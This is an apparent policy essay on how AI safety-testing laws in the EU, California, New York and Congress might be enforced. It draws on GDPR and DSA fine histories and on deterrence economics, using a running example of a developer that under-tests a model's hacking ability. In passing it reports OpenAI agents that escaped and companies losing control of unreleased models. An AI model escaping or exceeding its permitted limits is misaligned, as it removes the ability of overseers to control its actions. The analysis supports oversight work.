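Meta declined to accept the code, so it has to show that it complies with Article 55 by "alternative adequate means". The guidelines suggest that a provider in this position compare its measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warn that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta therefore has more to explain at the start. But to fine it for making one attempt per server, the Commission would have to prove what the state of the art required on the date of the test, and that Meta was at least negligent. The Commission could use the code as evidence, since most of Meta's competitors had accepted it, but Meta would reply that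 it had deliberately declined to.

A Chinese open-weight developer that had neither signed the code nor appointed a representative might not answer the AI Office. The office could fine it for not answering, but would have little prospect of collecting the money. To prove that the developer's tests understated what the model could do, officials would have to rely mainly on its published weights and technical papers and on their own retest.

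## What past EU digital enforcement suggests about the AI Act

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Enforcement of two older EU laws gives some idea of how long such cases will take, how large the fines will be and which breaches the Commission will pursue.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organisations use personal data since May 2018. Each member state has its own data protection authority, and a cross-border case normally goes to the authority in the country where the company has its main EU office. Fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

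The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year and act to reduce them. The Commission alone enforces those duties, and it can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

### How much companies have paid under the GDPR

European authorities, including Britain's, had imposed about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). That total includes a €746 million fine on Amazon that a Luxembourg court annulled in March 2026. Ireland imposed €4.04 billion of the remaining €6.4 billion or so, nearly two thirds. Its share is large because Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft all have their European headquarters there.

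Nearly all of the Irish total comes from three groups of companies. In the list of fines kept by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's companies account for €2.85 billion (71 per cent), TikTok for €875 million and LinkedIn for €310 million. The other fines, many of them on banks, councils and health services, add up to less than €4 million.

By April 2026 the Irish regulator had collected about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent of the fines it had imposed, and €17 million of that came from a single fine on Facebook. In Ireland a fine isn't payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. The eight Irish fines above €250 million were all still under appeal. All eight are among the ten largest GDPR fines in Europe, as was the one that Amazon overturned.

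Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, opened its investigation of Amazon's targeted advertising in 2019 and fined the company in July 2021, as Paperjam reported. A lower court upheld the fine in March 2025, but the Administrative Court annulled it a year later. The judges agreed that Amazon had broken the law. However, the EU's Court of Justice had meanwhile changed the case law on fines, so the regulator must now examine whether Amazon was negligent (CNPD, 2026). Amazon had changed its practices by then.

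The AI Act also allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. If the AI Office proved that a developer's test was too weak but collected no evidence of why the staff stopped at one attempt per server, it could lose its fine in the same way.

### How long the GDPR cases took

Irish cases against large technology companies have taken a median of about three years, ranging from 19 months to just over six years. These figures cover the ten fines on such companies that are listed with an inquiry number, and they assume that the number contains the year and month the inquiry began, as it appears to.

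Some of the slowest cases began with complaints that the privacy group noyb filed on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. Noyb complained about Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Google's Android, arguing that each gave users no real choice about consenting. Ireland's data protection authority handled the first three and decided them in December 2022 and January 2023, more than four and a half years later. France's authority handled the Android complaint because it concluded that Google's Irish office didn't yet control the relevant decisions, and it fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months after noyb filed.

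Four similar complaints can't prove that a single authority acting alone is always faster, and France also had fewer big companies to deal with. But disagreements between authorities clearly caused delays. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that other European authorities had overruled Ireland in about three quarters of the cases they decided jointly, usually to demand tougher action. The Irish Times (2023) also reported the council's finding that 64 per cent of the 159 enforcement measures in EU-wide cases were reprimands.

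Legislators have since tried to speed up these cases. A regulation that applies from April 2027 normally gives authorities 15 months to finish a cross-border investigation, or 12 for simpler cases, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. They can extend the deadline for complex cases, and a case against a large technology company will often be complex. Ireland's Data Protection Commission concluded four large inquiries in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

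### Cases under the Digital Services Act

The table below lists the main DSA cases up to early December 2026. Most of the dates come from the European Commission's register of enforcement actions. The Commission often splits one investigation into several parts, so a platform can appear more than once.

| Platform and subject | Opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
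| X: "verified" badges, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 |
| Temu: assessment of risks from illegal products | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 |
| AliExpress: assessment and reduction of risks from illegal products | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 |
| TikTok: rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | None | Commitments, August 2024 | 3 |
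| AliExpress: complaints, advertising and other duties | March 2024 | None | Commitments, June 2025 | 15 |
| TikTok: advertising archive | February 2024 | May 2025 | Commitments, December 2025 | 22 |
| Meta: tools for reporting content and appealing decisions | April 2024 | October 2025 | Commitments, November 2026 | 31 |
| X: illegal content and manipulated information | December 2023 | None | Open | 35 so far |
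| TikTok: safety of children's accounts | February 2024 | July 2026 | Open | 33 so far |
| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | Open | 31 so far |
| Meta: addictive design | May 2024 | July 2026 | Open | 30 so far |
| Temu: measures against illegal products | October 2024 | November 2026 | Open | 25 so far |
| Pornhub and similar sites | May 2025 | March 2026 | Open | 18 so far |

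The Commission also issued preliminary findings on TikTok in February and November 2026 and on Meta in April. That year it opened cases against Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com, and another into X's recommendation systems and its chatbot, Grok. It accepted plans from X in July and from Temu in October to correct the breaches for which it had fined them.

The three cases that ended in fines took just under two years on average. That average understates how long the Commission takes, because several cases from 2023 and early 2024 are still open and have already lasted longer than any of the three.

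The quickest case was very different from the others. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first submitting a risk assessment. The Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards while it investigated. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them permanently. The Commission didn't have to prove that the app was addictive, because TikTok should have submitted the assessment before the launch.

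### Whether the Commission punishes a poor assessment

The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches behind the Commission's first fine under the Act. X sold "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who the buyers were, left important information out of its archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. All three breaches concern transparency or honest design, and the Commission did not need to judge the quality of a risk assessment. It would be reasonable to expect the Commission to keep to cases that are easy to prove, such as a company's failure to publish a document, and this fine partly fits that expectation.

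The next two fines, however, were largely or entirely for poor assessments. They make up €750 million of the €870 million in DSA fines so far.

Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, submitted its risk assessment for 2024, but the European Commission objected to its contents. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu relied on general information about online shopping when it should have used evidence about its own site, and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. To establish the underestimate, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products on Temu. A very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child.

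AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, made a mistake closer to under-elicitation. According to a summary of the decision by CDE Almería, an EU documentation centre, AliExpress judged its system for removing illegal products by a single numerical indicator, which didn't properly measure whether the products stayed off the site. The company therefore overestimated how well the system worked. In its own tests, the Commission found that AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them.

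The Commission made a similar criticism of Meta in December 2026. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that Meta failed to properly assess how likely scam advertisements were to spread or how much harm they could do. The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can still reply, and the Commission could change its view.

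These cases suggest that the AI Office could punish a developer for running too weak a test, even if the developer reported it accurately and on time. In the example of the 40 practice servers, the developer's single attempt per server would correspond to AliExpress's poor indicator, and the AI Office's retest to the purchases from Temu. The comparison is imperfect because any laboratory can check whether a charger meets a published safety limit, while experts could disagree about how many attempts a hacking test needs. Temu's assessment was also much worse than most of what the leading AI developers publish.

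An Irish judgment from June 2026 may help with the harder cases. TikTok had appealed against a €530 million GDPR fine for letting staff in China view European users' data. It argued that it only had to satisfy itself that the data had enough protection. Arthur Cox (2026), an Irish law firm, reports that the High Court disagreed and held that if the law requires an assessment, "it must be a requirement to carry out an adequate assessment". The regulator did not have to do its own study of Chinese law and could rely on a gap in TikTok's assessment.

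If the EU's courts read Article 55 in the same way, the AI Office might be able to prove a breach without getting a higher score in its own retest. It could show from the logs that the developer left out tools any competent tester would have used. But the judgment doesn't bind those courts, and it concerns a different law. An AI developer will also certainly submit expert opinions, as TikTok did. The High Court sent the question of what measures to impose back to the regulator, which had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions and hadn't explained why TikTok's new privacy measures made no difference.

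### How large the first fines may be

The largest DSA fine, on AliExpress, is less than half the largest GDPR fine, the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. The fines on Temu and AliExpress were each roughly 0.4 per cent of their parent companies' yearly revenue, far below the 6 per cent limit. The Commission reduced AliExpress's fine partly because the DSA was new, and AI developers will surely ask for the same treatment.

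The AI Act caps fines at 3 per cent of turnover. If the Commission again used about a fifteenth of the maximum, a developer with €50 billion in turnover would pay around €100 million. This estimate is weak because it is based on only two fines. A developer that lied about its results would probably pay more than one that tested badly.

Companies should at least find it harder to postpone payment than they have in Ireland. An appeal to the EU's General Court doesn't automatically suspend a Commission fine, although the Commission normally accepts a bank guarantee in place of payment. The appeal can still take years. X, its parent company and Elon Musk each challenged the Commission's decision to fine X in February 2026, as heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* reports.

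### Reasons to expect faster cases

The AI Act should avoid the GDPR's worst delays because the Commission is the only enforcer for general-purpose models. The Commission doesn't have to wait for Ireland's regulator or negotiate a fine with other national authorities. It also has two decisions on poor risk assessments to build on, and many of the relevant developers have signed a code that describes in detail how to test a model.

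Evidence may also be easier to get. The Commission has to sample a marketplace with millions of changing products, but the AI Office can ask for one snapshot of a model and repeat the same test on it. This might take only weeks if the developer cooperates. OpenAI has already published much of the evidence about its escaped agents.

The TikTok rewards case shows what the Commission can do before a product spreads widely. A developer that wanted to release a model without any assessment of its hacking ability would be in a similar position to TikTok. But the developer could challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures.

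### Reasons to expect slower cases

The AI Office's safety unit has around 40 people. The Commission can charge platforms for their supervision under the DSA, and it charged them €58.2 million in 2024, according to Kroet (2025). The AI Act has no comparable fee for model providers, so the unit has to compete for money in the EU budget.

Developers also replace AI models faster than the Commission issues fines. In 2026 OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex in February to GPT-6 Astra by September, while even the fastest DSA fine took 19 months. NTD's *EU Fines Temu $232 Million* reports Temu's complaint that the fine concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did "not reflect the current state of our systems". The Commission fined Temu anyway, so an AI developer couldn't escape a fine just by releasing a new model. But the developer could have deleted the old snapshot by the time anyone asked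 to test it.

The dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models could also delay the first cases, because the Commission may prefer to talk with developers rather than risk losing in court.

When the Commission fined X, Chan warned in an Associated Press report that the decision could revive tensions with Washington over free speech. Later that month, the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the DSA, from entering the country. In the year after the fine on X, the Commission fined two Chinese companies under the DSA and no American ones. Its cases against Meta are older than the one against Temu but haven't led to a fine.

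American pressure may well explain part of this difference. But it is also easier to show that a charger is dangerous than that Instagram is addictive, and the Commission did issue several preliminary findings against Meta in the same year. The leading AI developers are mostly American, and cases against them will face both American pressure and the difficulty of proof.

Enforcement of the AI Act will probably be faster than GDPR enforcement was in Ireland, but no faster than enforcement of the DSA. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027 and takes between 19 and 28 months, it will decide between August 2028 and May 2029. Binding commitments could come sooner. So could a first fine for failing to answer a request or supply a required document, because the AI Office wouldn't need to judge a test before imposing it.

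### What would change this forecast

| What to watch | Sign of faster or stricter enforcement | Sign of slower or weaker enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening a case to preliminary findings | Under nine months, as with X and Temu | More than 15 months, as with AliExpress |
| Evidence in the first cases | The AI Office tests a model itself | It relies on documents and the developer's replies |
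| Subject of the first findings | The quality of an assessment | Missing documents or late replies |
| Meta's scam-advertising case | A fine during 2027 | No decision by the end of 2027 |
| X's appeal | The General Court upholds the fine | The court annuls it or cuts it sharply |

The Meta case will be especially informative because it concerns the quality of an American company's risk assessments. A fine would show that the Commission is willing to punish such a company for a poor assessment despite objections from Washington. If the case ends in commitments, the outcome will be harder to interpret, since Meta may have offered enough to solve the problem.

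The AI Office's first evaluation of a model under Article 92 would reveal more about the office's technical ability. If the office can get a snapshot of the model, run its own tests and explain the results within a few months, its small staff may matter less than critics fear. If the evaluation takes a year, the developer will probably have replaced the model, and officials will have to decide whether to continue the old case or start again with the new model.

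## Whether the penalties can deter the largest developers

Even if a regulator proves a breach, the penalty may be too small to change how a developer behaves. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion by July 2026. The maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, which the two companies together take in about every five minutes at that rate.

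### The ceilings and their history

The last column of the table shows how long a developer with $50 billion in yearly turnover would need to earn the maximum penalty.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 11 or 32 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315 | In the low millions of dollars | Less than an hour |
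| California's unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | 1.6 seconds |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

An earlier version of California's bill capped penalties at $10 million, ten times the final limit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the reduction among the amendments that answered opponents' concerns. The earlier version also had tiers, with larger penalties for worse violations. The final text has a single cap and specifies only that the amount depends on severity. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

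SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence. If the computing cost $500 million, the limits would have been $50 million and $150 million. But those penalties were for models that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so they wouldn't have applied to a developer that only filed a document late. Newsom wrote in his veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", and a year later he signed a bill that capped penalties at $1 million.

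New York made a similar cut. The version of RAISE that passed in 2025 allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones, plus $10,000 for each breach of its whistleblower protections. The amended act lowers the first two amounts to $1 million and $3 million.

Once a company's turnover exceeds €500 million, the EU's maximum fine is a percentage of that turnover instead of a fixed sum, so the maximum for the leading developers rises with their revenue.

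### How counting violations multiplies a small sum

SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation. Suppose a developer promised ten attempts at each of the 40 practice servers, made only one at each, and reported the score of 4 as the result of ten. The Attorney General could allege one breach of the framework, one false statement in the system card and three more in the confidential summaries for the next three quarters. Those five violations would carry penalties of up to $5 million. A more aggressive lawyer might count one broken promise per server and ask for $40 million, which the example developer earns in seven hours, but a judge could well treat the whole test as one breach.

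The way a court counts violations affects the total penalty far more under the unfair competition law. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who received a misrepresentation, however many false statements it contained. In the pelvic mesh case against Johnson & Johnson, the trial judge counted about 275,000 deceptive communications and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, or $344 million in total. An appeals court reduced the total to $302 million by removing the penalties for sales representatives' conversations, because the state hadn't proved what the representatives said in each one.

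If a developer made a misleading claim about its testing to 200,000 customers, the $2,500 penalties could theoretically total $500 million. The state would have trouble winning close to that much. Few customers read a system card, so the state would do better to rely on a claim from a sales page or a contract. The judge must also weigh the seriousness of the conduct and the company's assets, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. Even so, this old law is probably a bigger financial threat to a large developer than SB 53.

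### Daily penalties proposed in Congress

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to set enforceable safety and security standards for the most advanced AI, according to a Schatz news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the federal government before release. Grube (2026) reports in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* that Schatz, Warner and their colleague Andy Kim tried to force a vote on it.

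Penalties would reach $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). One violation lasting 100 days would cost up to $25 million. Mills also gives the figure as $250,000 per day, without "per violation". Under that version, a company with several breaches at once would face a much smaller penalty.

A separate bill that Warner had introduced in July would require developers to register their models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the government would get access but no power to approve the release or require safeguards. The bill covers models that perform well at dangerous tasks or "could be modified" to do so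 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). A developer therefore could not avoid the bill's requirements just because its own weak test gave a low score, though it might not realise that the bill covered its model.

The House's draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act may carry higher penalties than SB 53. Roll Call reports up to $1 million per day for breaking its safety requirements, and ArcaMax reports the same for failing an audit duty or making a material misrepresentation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* instead gives $1 million per violation, which would be no stricter than SB 53. The difference matters because the draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

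Daily penalties work best when the company can end the breach, for example by filing a missing document, because they give it a reason to act quickly. They are harder to apply to an inadequate test. The developer will say that the violation ended when it finished the test, and the regulator will say that it continues for as long as the company sells the model without an adequate assessment. Congress could settle the dispute by writing the regulator's interpretation into the law, which would also give the developer a reason to repeat the test.

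### When a penalty is large enough

In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh what they gain from an offence against what it will probably cost them. For a company that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, a penalty deters a breach if

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

where *p* is the chance of having to pay, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain from the breach.

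If the developer with $50 billion in turnover has a 10 per cent chance of paying the maximum penalty, its expected cost is $100,000 for one violation of SB 53 and $150 million under the AI Act, where its maximum penalty is $1.5 billion.

The company's gain depends on why staff cut the test short. Not making ten attempts at each practice server saves only about $4,000 in computing, but the time saved is worth much more. Suppose proper testing would delay the release by a week, and the new model would raise the company's revenue by 10 per cent, or $5 billion a year. A week of that extra revenue is $96 million, so if half of it is profit, the company gains $48 million by skipping the work. It gains even more if a high score would have triggered safeguards that took 13 weeks to build.

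The table shows how likely a penalty must be to deter each breach. The middle column assumes a fine in line with the Commission's recent fines for poor risk assessments.

| Gain from the breach | $1 million penalty | $100 million penalty | $1.5 billion penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 in computing | 0.4% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| $48 million from releasing a week earlier | Cannot deter | 48% | 3.2% |
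| $625 million from avoiding a 13-week delay | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 42% |

On these assumptions, a company certain to pay California's maximum fine would still net $47 million by releasing a week early. The $1 million cap is enough to make a rational company file a document or run a cheap test, but not to make it postpone a launch. The EU's maximum fine could be enough to delay a launch, provided the Commission sometimes imposes fines close to it.

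A week's head start might be worth far less than $48 million if customers wait, or more if a rival is about to release its own model. Fines also arrive late, and if the company discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year, it will treat a fine three years away as about a quarter smaller than the same fine today.

A legislature might instead want the penalty to reflect the harm a breach could do. If a weak test raised the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, the expected damage would be $10 million. If the company had a 10 per cent chance of being penalised, the penalty would have to be $100 million for its expected cost to equal that damage.

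### How likely a penalty is

Nobody knows *p* for AI testing laws. The best estimate for corporate fraud comes from a natural experiment. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old books closely. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared how many frauds came to light at these companies and at others, and concluded that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times.

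If a third of breaches were discovered and the state won a penalty in a third of those cases, *p*, the chance that a breach is penalised, would be about 11 per cent. It is surely much higher for a missing framework, which anyone can notice. It is probably lower for a weak test of an internal model. Auditors, short sellers and financial journalists study listed companies' accounts, but only a handful of employees may know an AI developer's raw scores, and they may never report them.

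### What happens when regulators do fine companies

Real companies respond to penalties less predictably than Becker's condition implies, which treats doubling the penalty as equal to doubling the chance of paying it. Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues pooled earlier research in *What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2016). They found little consistent effect from any single measure, including punishment, and better results where regulators combined several, such as inspections, advice and sanctions.

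Evidence from environmental fines is more encouraging. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward followed more than 200 American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). In the year after a state's regulator fined a mill for breaching its water pollution permit, violations across the state fell by about two thirds. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined one, apparently because they took the regulator more seriously. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

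This suggests that even a modest fine on one AI developer could change what the others do. All the large developers would certainly hear about it. But the mills had numerical limits on their discharges and had to report measurements every month, so a regulator could see most violations in the reports. A developer that saw California fine a rival for a missing document might publish its own documents more carefully but still make only one attempt per server.

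There is also evidence for fining repeat offenders more, as New York does. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), by Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer, models how American industrial plants respond to air pollution rules. Regulators watch persistent violators more closely and fine them more heavily. The paper estimates that if regulators stopped doing this but kept the overall level of fines the same, damage from pollution would rise by 164 per cent. That figure comes from a simulation, but the reasoning also applies to AI developers, since a company with a clean record has more reason to keep it if later violations bring heavier fines. New York's increase from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones is in the right direction, but it is much too small to have this effect on a company with billions in revenue.

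### Fines that companies treat as a price

A fine can increase the behaviour it penalises. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting and now felt they were paying for a service.

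The day-care study observed parents rather than a company with a legal department, so it can't show that SB 53's penalty will increase bad testing, but it does describe a real danger. An engineer who argues for another week of tests because the company promised them may lose to a manager who points out that breaking the promise costs $1 million.

DuPont's use of C8, a toxic chemical it released for decades from a plant in West Virginia, is a case closer to AI. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales studied it in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), using internal documents disclosed in court. DuPont knew about the danger in the 1980s and considered ways to reduce the pollution, but it kept polluting and eventually paid around a billion dollars. Shapira and Zingales calculated that this was still the profitable choice at the time if DuPont thought its chance of being caught was below about one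 in five. They partly blame the company's control over the information that regulators, courts and the public needed. AI developers have at least as much control over their test results.

### Whether lost trust makes up for small fines

Companies often lose more from the news of misconduct than from the fine. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, examined 585 American companies that regulators had accused of misstating their accounts. The legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The researchers subtracted those penalties and the effect of correcting the false accounts from the fall in the companies' market value, and estimated that the remaining loss, which they attributed to reputation, was more than seven times as large as the penalties.

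Publicity may not deter developers where SB 53's penalty can't, because the reputational loss seems to depend on who the victims are. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found that British financial firms suffered reputational losses almost nine times their fines, but only when they had wronged their own customers or investors. They found no such loss when a firm had harmed other people. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly had got a similar result for pollution in 2005, finding that polluters' share prices fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties and no more.

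A developer that hides its model's hacking ability mainly endangers strangers, as a polluter does. Its customers get the model they paid for, and some may be pleased that it is more capable than they thought. But a bank that learns a developer lied in a system card may also doubt what the developer has told it about data security. Being caught in a lie probably damages a developer's reputation fairly badly, though running a weak test hardly does.

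### Sanctions other than fines

**Court orders.** An order that delayed the example developer's new model by a month would cost it about $208 million in profit, about 200 times SB 53's maximum penalty. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for injunctions directly. The Attorney General can still do so under the unfair competition law, which California is using to seek changes at OpenAI. A company that intentionally disobeys an injunction under that law faces a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. That is trivial for a large developer, and the judge's power to hold it in contempt is the more serious threat.

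**Withdrawal from the market.** If the developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing those customers for a month would cost it about $830 million in sales, more than half the maximum fine. But withdrawal would also take the model away from every European business that relied on it, so developers may doubt that the Commission would order it over a weak test. American regulators could get a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to let the government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies. Blocking a model before release harms customers less, because they aren't using it yet, so the threat is more credible.

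**Disclosure to investors.** Listed American companies must tell investors about material legal proceedings, and $1 million is rarely material to the largest developers. A stricter rule covers environmental cases brought by a government, which a company must disclose if the penalty could reach $300,000, or a higher threshold of its choice up to $1 million. Securities regulators could write the same rule for AI safety cases. Investors would then learn of a case long before a judgment, and shareholders could sue if the company had misled them about it.

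Managers can't treat prison as a business expense, as a company can with a fine. American judges sentenced two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017 over the diesel fraud, one for 40 months and the other for seven years. The penalties in SB 53 and in the AI Act's rules for model providers fall only on the company. Executives would take seriously a law that made them personally liable for knowingly false test results. Extending liability to honest misjudgements would be a mistake, because engineers would stop writing down the doubts that investigators rely on.

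### Arguments for and against low penalties

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected even to a $1 million penalty. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called it excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The objection to the amount is weak because $1 million is the maximum in the text that Public.Law reproduces, so a court can impose a much smaller penalty for a minor error. A chance to correct mistakes would be reasonable for incomplete documents. It would be a serious mistake to allow the same for false statements, since a developer could lie until someone caught it and then publish the true score without penalty.

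Concern for smaller firms is a better argument for low penalties in general than for California's $1 million cap, which applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The cap is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over that threshold and 0.002 per cent for one with $50 billion, so it is hardest on the smallest companies it covers. A percentage cap would be the same share of revenue for every company, although the EU's alternative maximum of €15 million could still be severe for a small provider.

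Uncertainty about what counts as good testing is a more serious problem. Without an agreed number of attempts per test, a company facing a $1.5 billion fine may make a hundred, or delay a useful model for months, to be safe. Large penalties under SB 53 could also backfire by making vague frameworks even more attractive. A cap of $100 million might lead more developers to promise only "appropriate testing". California would need to set some minimum testing requirements before a far higher penalty could do much good.

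The strongest argument against low penalties comes from competition between developers. Anthropic warned in its letter supporting SB 53 that, without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A penalty worth a few minutes' revenue does little to change those incentives. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told the Senate in September that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They didn't specify in their letter how large the penalties should be, but a binding standard with a $1 million penalty would still do little to change developers' incentives.

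Supporters of low penalties also worry that high ones would make developers less candid. OpenAI published the admissions in its GPT-5.3-Codex system card that the Midas Project later used against it, and with $100 million at stake its lawyers might have removed them. To encourage candour, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, proposes charging a company that confesses slightly less than the penalty it would expect on average if it kept quiet. If hiding a weak test carried a 10 per cent chance of a $100 million penalty, a developer that reported it would pay just under $10 million.

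In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found some support for keeping the threat. They studied American companies that could report their own environmental violations in return for lower penalties. Companies were more likely to do so if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. With a $1 million cap and the same 10 per cent chance, a Californian developer would pay just under $100,000 if it confessed and could expect to lose about $100,000 if it stayed silent. The bad publicity from a confession could easily cost it more than either amount.
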